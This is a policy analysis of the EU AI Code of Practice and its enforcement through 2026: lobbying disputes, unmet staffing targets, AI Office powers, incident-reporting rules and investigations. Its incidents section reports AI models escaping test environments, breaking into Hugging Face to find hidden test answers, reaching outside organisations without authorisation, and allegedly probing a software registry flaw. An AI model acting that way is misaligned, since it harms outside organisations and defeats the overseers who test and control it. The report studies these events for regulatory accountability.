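Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued that the process itself favoured the industry. In *Coded for Privileged Access*, published by Corporate Europe Observatory in April 2025, they reported that the chairs had held workshops only for model providers, and that nearly half of the invited firms were US companies. About 350 other organisations took part mainly through large online meetings, submitting questions in advance and voting for the ones they wanted answered. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft.

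The campaigners also found that Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk. The third draft made that change.

Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunities "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend. Haeck reported a better answer from CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, which said that providers were the main subjects of the Code but only 5 percent of the participants. Drafters of technical rules need to know whether companies can carry them out. That justifies separate meetings with providers, but not the long wait for a civil society workshop.

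Bengio called the process "exemplary" two weeks after the campaigners published their findings. This is the closest he came to a reply, but Hersey's report does not connect the remark to their complaint.

The industry's access also does not prove that it influenced the text. The change on discrimination matches what Google and Microsoft requested, but it also follows from the drafters' reading of the Act. The industry lost on other points, since assessing the risk of harmful manipulation stayed compulsory despite a request to remove it, and so did outside evaluation. However, the removal of the named RAND security level suggests that the industry did have some influence.

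The campaigners' complaint about consultants concerned the Commission more than the drafters. The Commission had hired three organisations to help run the process, all with ties to large technology companies. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award while working on the Code. Insiders told the campaigners that the consultants prepared meetings and summarised written submissions, which could have affected what the chairs read. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June.

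Complaints about access to the drafts continued into July. Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati, a researcher at The Future Society, wrote in June that the Commission had given a few US companies exclusive access to the latest text. In July, members of Parliament complained that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on major changes. Dawn reported that EU officials denied that industry pressure had weakened the Code.

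### Outside experts

Several independent experts shared the drafters' high opinion of the chapter. CSET's analysts said it went "far beyond current industry practices". Papadatos, who had given feedback during the drafting, called the Code "a massive step in the right direction". He noted that no company's existing policy fully covered all four compulsory risks. Anthropic's, for example, did not address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. He also valued the requirement to estimate how likely and how severe a harm would be, since companies usually measured only what a model could do.

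The Ada Lovelace Institute was less impressed by the March draft. It welcomed the stronger rule on outside evaluation but thought the safeguards had been "considerably diluted" since November. It saw the draft as mostly a collection of existing company practices and voluntary promises, useful for compliance but not a much higher standard. The two assessments are compatible if the drafters took the best practices of several companies and asked every signatory to adopt all of them.

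Supporters of the final text had reservations too. CSET regretted how little the public would see, because companies must publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Papadatos doubted that fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, would deter companies that already spend far more than they earn. He also wanted regulators to eventually set limits on acceptable risk, as US aviation authorities do by requiring catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

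Some technical critics rejected the whole approach. *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares limiting the inherent risk of AI models to limiting the inherent risk of electric motors, which would only make the motors useless. It favours rules for specific applications. The Ada Lovelace Institute used nearly the same comparison to argue the opposite, saying that regulators set safety standards for car engines because thousands of vehicles depend on them. This disagreement is about the AI Act, which had already established that providers of the most advanced models would have their own duties before Bengio and the other drafters began work.

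## Have the conditions the drafters set for the Code been met?

By December 2026, the Commission had not clearly met any of the drafters' conditions in full. In the chairs' statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, Bengio and the other eight drafters said the Code was only part of a wider system and listed six things the Commission still had to do.

| What the drafters asked for | Status in December 2026 | Evidence |
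|---|---|---|
| Updates about every two years, with guidance in between | Partly met | The AI Office has worked on guidance; a two-yearly update would not be due until July 2027 |
| Systemic-risk duties only for the most advanced models | Unknown | The first safety requests went to leading developers, but a change to the compute threshold is unconfirmed |
| A whistleblower channel | Partly met | One opened in November 2025; its guarantees may fall short of the request |
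| An AI safety unit of 100 people | Unmet | The unit has a little over 40 |
| A unit to track the frontier of AI | Unknown | An outside panel does some of this work |
| More international work | Unknown | Little public evidence either way |

### Who signed

Most of the leading Western companies signed the Code. When the duties took effect in August 2025, the Commission's list had about two dozen signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others were small firms with no model near the compute threshold, so the Safety and Security chapter does not apply to them.

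Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and objected to other parts of the Code, especially the copyright rules. This was a good result for the chapter, which Bengio co-wrote, because a company that disliked much of the Code still accepted that part. Neither Meta nor any leading Chinese developer signed any part of the Code.

Outsiders can see little of what signatories have done since, because the Code requires them to publish little. The best public evidence of how they behave comes from the security incidents of 2026.

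### Updates, scope and whistleblowers

The drafters wanted the Commission to announce, on the day the Code came out, a schedule for updating the chapter. Each review would draw on advice from independent experts but could be lighter than the original nine-month drafting process. In very rare cases, an emergency update could take effect immediately.

The drafters also asked the AI Office for continuous guidance, and there has been some progress on this. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of an AI Office workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be. The AI Office has also asked experts for input on evaluating models with systemic risk, according to the Commission's *Call for participants*.

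The drafters suggested four ways the Commission could adjust the scope: raise the compute threshold, give companies a fast way to contest the presumption of systemic risk, use measures other than computation, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explained how to contest the presumption but left the threshold unchanged. It is unclear whether the Commission has changed the threshold since. The threshold matters because the drafters' defence of the burden relied on few companies carrying it.

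The drafters asked for a whistleblower channel at the AI Office because they thought existing legal protections were too limited for people who report dangers at AI companies. They wanted it to offer the same rights as national channels, including deadlines for a response. In November 2025 the Commission opened an online tool through which people can report suspected breaches of the AI Act and answer follow-up questions anonymously. The tool meets the main request, but it is less clear whether it gives users every right the drafters listed.

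### Staff and expertise

The drafters asked the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by using headhunters, paying well above normal government salaries and hiring quickly.

In late July 2026, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. The two reports probably describe the same unit. Virkkunen's figure for the safety unit is better to compare with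 the target because she named the unit the drafters wanted to expand.

The AI Office as a whole looks closer to its target of 200 people, with 140. But it also promotes AI research and innovation, so not all of its staff work on implementing the Act.

Lawmakers shared the drafters' concern. On 18 May 2026, five members of Parliament from different political groups, including Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak, warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not seem to match "the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks", The Next Web reported. Bengio had raised the same problem in February as his closing point at a session of the AI summit in India, and a lawmaker endorsed it.

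The drafters also worried that the AI Office's staff were too busy with urgent deadlines to follow new developments. They wrote that it was "nobody's job" to scan the frontier of AI and work out what it meant for the Office. They asked for a dedicated unit of people with strong technical records.

The Scientific Panel, of which Bengio is a member, fills part of this gap. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which companies lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI systems that improve themselves. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records another meeting on 23 November, its first in person. But the panel's members have other jobs, so it is a poor substitute for full-time staff. They also sign a confidentiality declaration, so the public is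 unlikely to learn what Bengio advised.

The drafters expected the AI Office to learn things about companies' risk management that no other regulator knew, and wanted it to use that knowledge in talks with other governments. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has done so. Meanwhile, other countries have taken their own approaches. In July 2026, two members of the US Congress proposed a law requiring developers to be able to shut down their most expensive models, and 29 countries joined a new AI organisation that China had promoted.

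### The powers in force since August 2026

During the Code's first year, the AI Office could only ask companies to cooperate, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to compel them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers of increasing severity, which are backed by fines.

- Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information, including Model Reports.
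- Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do this, and the company must give them access.
- Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also make the company restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
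- Under Article 101, it can fine a company. The upper limit is 3 percent of worldwide turnover for any company with a turnover above €500 million, and €15 million for smaller ones.

The Commission can fine a company for breaching its main duties, ignoring a request or sending misleading information. When setting the fine, it must take into account the commitments the company made in a code of practice, so signing still has some legal effect after a breach.

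The Next Web reported that in the months before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Article 92 addresses this problem, and detailed rules on access have applied since 10 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) explains that the rules also cover the choice of experts and a company's right to see its file and respond to preliminary findings before it is fined.

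The Scientific Panel can also formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, and the AI Office can respond by evaluating the model. Bengio helped write the rules and now belongs to the panel, which can prompt an investigation under them.

### The incidents of 2026

The first test came days before the powers took effect. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the hidden answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then said one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

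The OpenAI incident involved loss of control and cyberattacks, two of the four risks that every signatory must always assess. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told The Next Web that "we got lucky this time".

By signing the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to assess and reduce these risks. The incidents raise the question of whether the companies' tests were secure enough for models this capable. They do not prove that either company broke its promise, since a company can follow a reasonable procedure and still miss something.

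### What companies have to report

Commitment 9 of the Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to track and document serious incidents, report them to the AI Office and take corrective action. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that these duties apply throughout a model's life, including before release. The drafters wanted companies to start keeping records before anything went wrong, because information about an incident's causes is often scattered or overwritten by the time a company notices the incident. They also specified that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

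The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then has to send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

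OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but Benifei complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both can be true, because the reports go to the AI Office and companies have no duty to inform Parliament.

OpenAI did not report two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 2026). In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. The other, in May, involved RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers revealed it in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

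Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, and the rules make that possible. The AI Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Companies also need to mention near misses only in a report on a serious incident. If an agent tries to break into a system and fails, the company may therefore never tell the AI Office, even though the attempt reveals much the same about the model as a successful one would.

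*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) similarly argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that companies might not have to report future ones. Herbosch sits on the Scientific Panel, so the AI Office has at least one adviser who sees this as a weakness.

In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed further cases in which its models had taken unexpected actions and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster.

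### Do the rules cover models in testing?

A bigger legal problem is that both break-ins happened during tests. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers thought this exemption put the incidents outside the AI Office's authority.

Article 55, however, requires companies to assess risks that come from developing a model, which would mean little if nothing before release counted. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The exemption also covers only models not yet on the market, so if Sol was already on sale in the EU when it escaped, OpenAI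 would find it harder to rely on it for that model. The Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

The Code is clearer than the law on this point. Its signatories recognise that they should manage risk throughout a model's life, including "during development that occurs before and after" release. But the Code cannot extend the Commission's powers, so if the Act does not cover a test, the Commission cannot fine a company for breaking a promise about it.

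### The Commission's first investigations

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had sent requests for information to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen did not name them, but said other developers had received no requests because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

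The Commission asked how the companies prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. The Safety and Security chapter has rules on all three. By October, Virkkunen also described a question about whether companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

The Commission's public tone hardened as more incidents came to light. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. On 9 October Virkkunen said that the AI Act was adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Her confidence is hard to reconcile with the dispute over testing, which only a Commission decision,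 and probably a court ruling, can settle.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for more detail about the break-ins, including whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

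In early December, Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing their replies, Stanciuc reported.
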